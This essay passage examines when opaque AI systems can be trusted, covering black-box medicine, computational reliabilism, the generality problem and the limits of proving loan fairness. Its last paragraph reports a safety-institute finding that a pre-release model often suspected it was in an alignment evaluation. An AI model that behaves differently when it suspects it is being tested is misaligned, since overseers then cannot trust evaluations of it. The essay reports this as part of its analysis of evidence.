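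An explanation of the proof may come later. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the argument in the style of ordinary number theory. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't fully prove any of them. The mathematician Terence Tao thinks his profession should give less credit for proving something first and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing. Mathematicians would then eventually find the right proof of a result as well as the first one.

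STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission for 2027 to include a video of an author explaining the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but they may submit at most five papers, which the conference makes public under their names. A video cannot show that a theorem is true, and an author could presumably read out a script written by a model. But authors who can't explain their work now risk being found out by anyone who asks them about it.

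### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis while they look for an explanation of it, and doctors have long used drugs without knowing how they work. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, compares AI to such drugs in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. They were right to use both, because there was good evidence that the drugs worked. London argues that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, confirming that a system is accurate matters more than explaining how it gets its results. If a hospital chose a less accurate system because doctors could understand it, patients would get worse care.

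A convincing explanation can even do harm if doctors accept it in place of a test. In the 1980s many doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack. They knew that patients with these irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly and that the drugs suppressed the beats, so they expected the drugs to prevent deaths. Then researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

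The same trial shows how much evidence London's argument needs. It assigned patients at random and measured what happened to them when doctors used the drugs. An accuracy figure for an AI system usually comes from comparing its predictions with old records, which is a much weaker test. The pneumonia model passed that test despite its asthma error. London's argument therefore gives strong support for using an opaque system that has done well in a proper trial, but only weak support for using one that has merely matched past data.

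Drugs also tend to be more consistent than AI systems. An aspirin tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital, whereas a model's output depends on how each hospital records its data. Developers may also update a model after the trial, and the trial's result then applies to a version that nobody uses any more.

### Computational reliabilism

*Grounds for Trust* (2018), by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, gives a more general account of when people may believe an opaque program. It is about computer simulations, which involve too many calculations for anyone to follow. The paper starts from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this theory, a person can know there is a cup on the table by looking, without knowing how eyes work. According to Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, people are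 justified in believing a program's results if the program gives trustworthy results most of the time.

They describe four sources of evidence for this. For a program that finds fractures in X-rays, they might look like this:

| Source of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | The code does what its design specifies, and its findings match known fractures |
| Robustness analysis | Findings stay the same when the image is slightly darker or tilted |
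| History of successes and failures | Similar programs have worked, or failed, in other hospitals |
| Expert knowledge | Radiologists judge the methods sound and the findings plausible |

None of this requires anyone to follow the program's reasoning in a particular case. In 2021 Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the theory to medical AI, arguing that opacity is less of an obstacle to knowledge than many critics think. The theory requires more than a good test score, because the methods behind the program and the failures of similar programs also count.

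A program's record of accuracy gives a different kind of assurance from a formal proof. If an X-ray program is right 95 per cent of the time, a doctor may be justified in believing each of 100 findings, although about five of them will be false. A proof checker's kernel checks each proof individually, so the result doesn't depend on how many bad proofs the same author has written.

The 95 per cent also depends on which cases one counts, which philosophers call the generality problem. Suppose the program has read 10,000 X-rays and got 9,500 right, but 200 of the 10,000 came from portable machines and it got only 140 of those right. A doctor looking at a portable X-ray could describe the process as "reading X-rays", which is 95 per cent reliable, or as "reading portable X-rays", which is 70 per cent reliable. The narrower description is more useful here. But the X-ray may also come from a child,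 or from a hospital that bought new machines last week, and each added detail leaves fewer past cases to count, until there are none.

### Limits of a good record

New conditions are a problem for any argument from past performance. A model may get worse without anyone noticing when a hospital changes its equipment, whereas a theorem stays true. Defenders of computational reliabilism can say that robustness analysis is meant to address this. It helps with changes that developers have thought of, such as darker images, and monitoring can reveal others after they have affected some patients.

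A reliable system may also build in values that its users don't share. Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist, raised this objection in 2019 about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments by how long they extended life. Suppose one treatment gives patients an average of 24 months with severe side effects and another gives 20 months with mild ones. A system that ranks by survival will put the first on top, and its figures may be accurate. But a patient who would give up four months to avoid the side effects has received a value judgement that looks like a medical finding. No number of correct survival predictions would show that the ranking is right for that patient.

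Durán and Jongsma accept much of this. They hold that a reliable result gives a doctor justified knowledge, which is necessary but not sufficient for acting on the result, so doctor and patient still have to discuss what to do. That seems right, but it weakens the practical case for opaque systems. For that discussion, the doctor and patient need to know what the system was designed to achieve, even if they don't need to know how it calculated the answer.

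A good record also can't replace an explanation when people are owed one, as European law recognises they are for some automated decisions. A theorem about prime numbers doesn't raise this problem, because nobody needs to appeal against it. But someone refused a loan by a system that is right 99 per cent of the time may be among the other 1 per cent, and they can't find out from the record.

### Why nobody can prove that a loan is fair

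Before a lender could publish its program with a proof, checked by several kernels, that every decision was fair, someone would have to define "fair" in Lean. Mathematicians have agreed for well over a century on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but people disagree about what makes a loan decision fair, as they did about COMPAS scores. A proof that the program met one definition would not persuade someone who held another that its decisions were fair.

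A lender could prove narrower claims about its program, such as that changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision, or that a higher income never lowers the score. Such a proof would be valuable because it would cover every possible applicant, while a test covers only those in the sample. But a program that refused everybody would satisfy both claims, and so might one that marked people down for living in a poor district. Nobody could have proved Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's theorem, because it was false, but it could be very easy to prove that a program meets a faulty definition of fairness. The lender could then truthfully advertise the program as "formally verified".

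Many decisions also depend on facts that logic alone cannot prove, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a patient has sepsis. A proof that the applicant will repay would need premises, such as that the applicant's recorded income is correct and that future borrowers will behave like past ones. If a premise is false, the conclusion may be false too, even though every step is valid. A kernel could confirm that the program applied its formula correctly to the record, which is useful to know, but applicants seldom dispute that.

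For most AI decisions, then, people have to rely on tests and experience. Tests of behaviour are weaker evidence when a model suspects that someone is testing it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.
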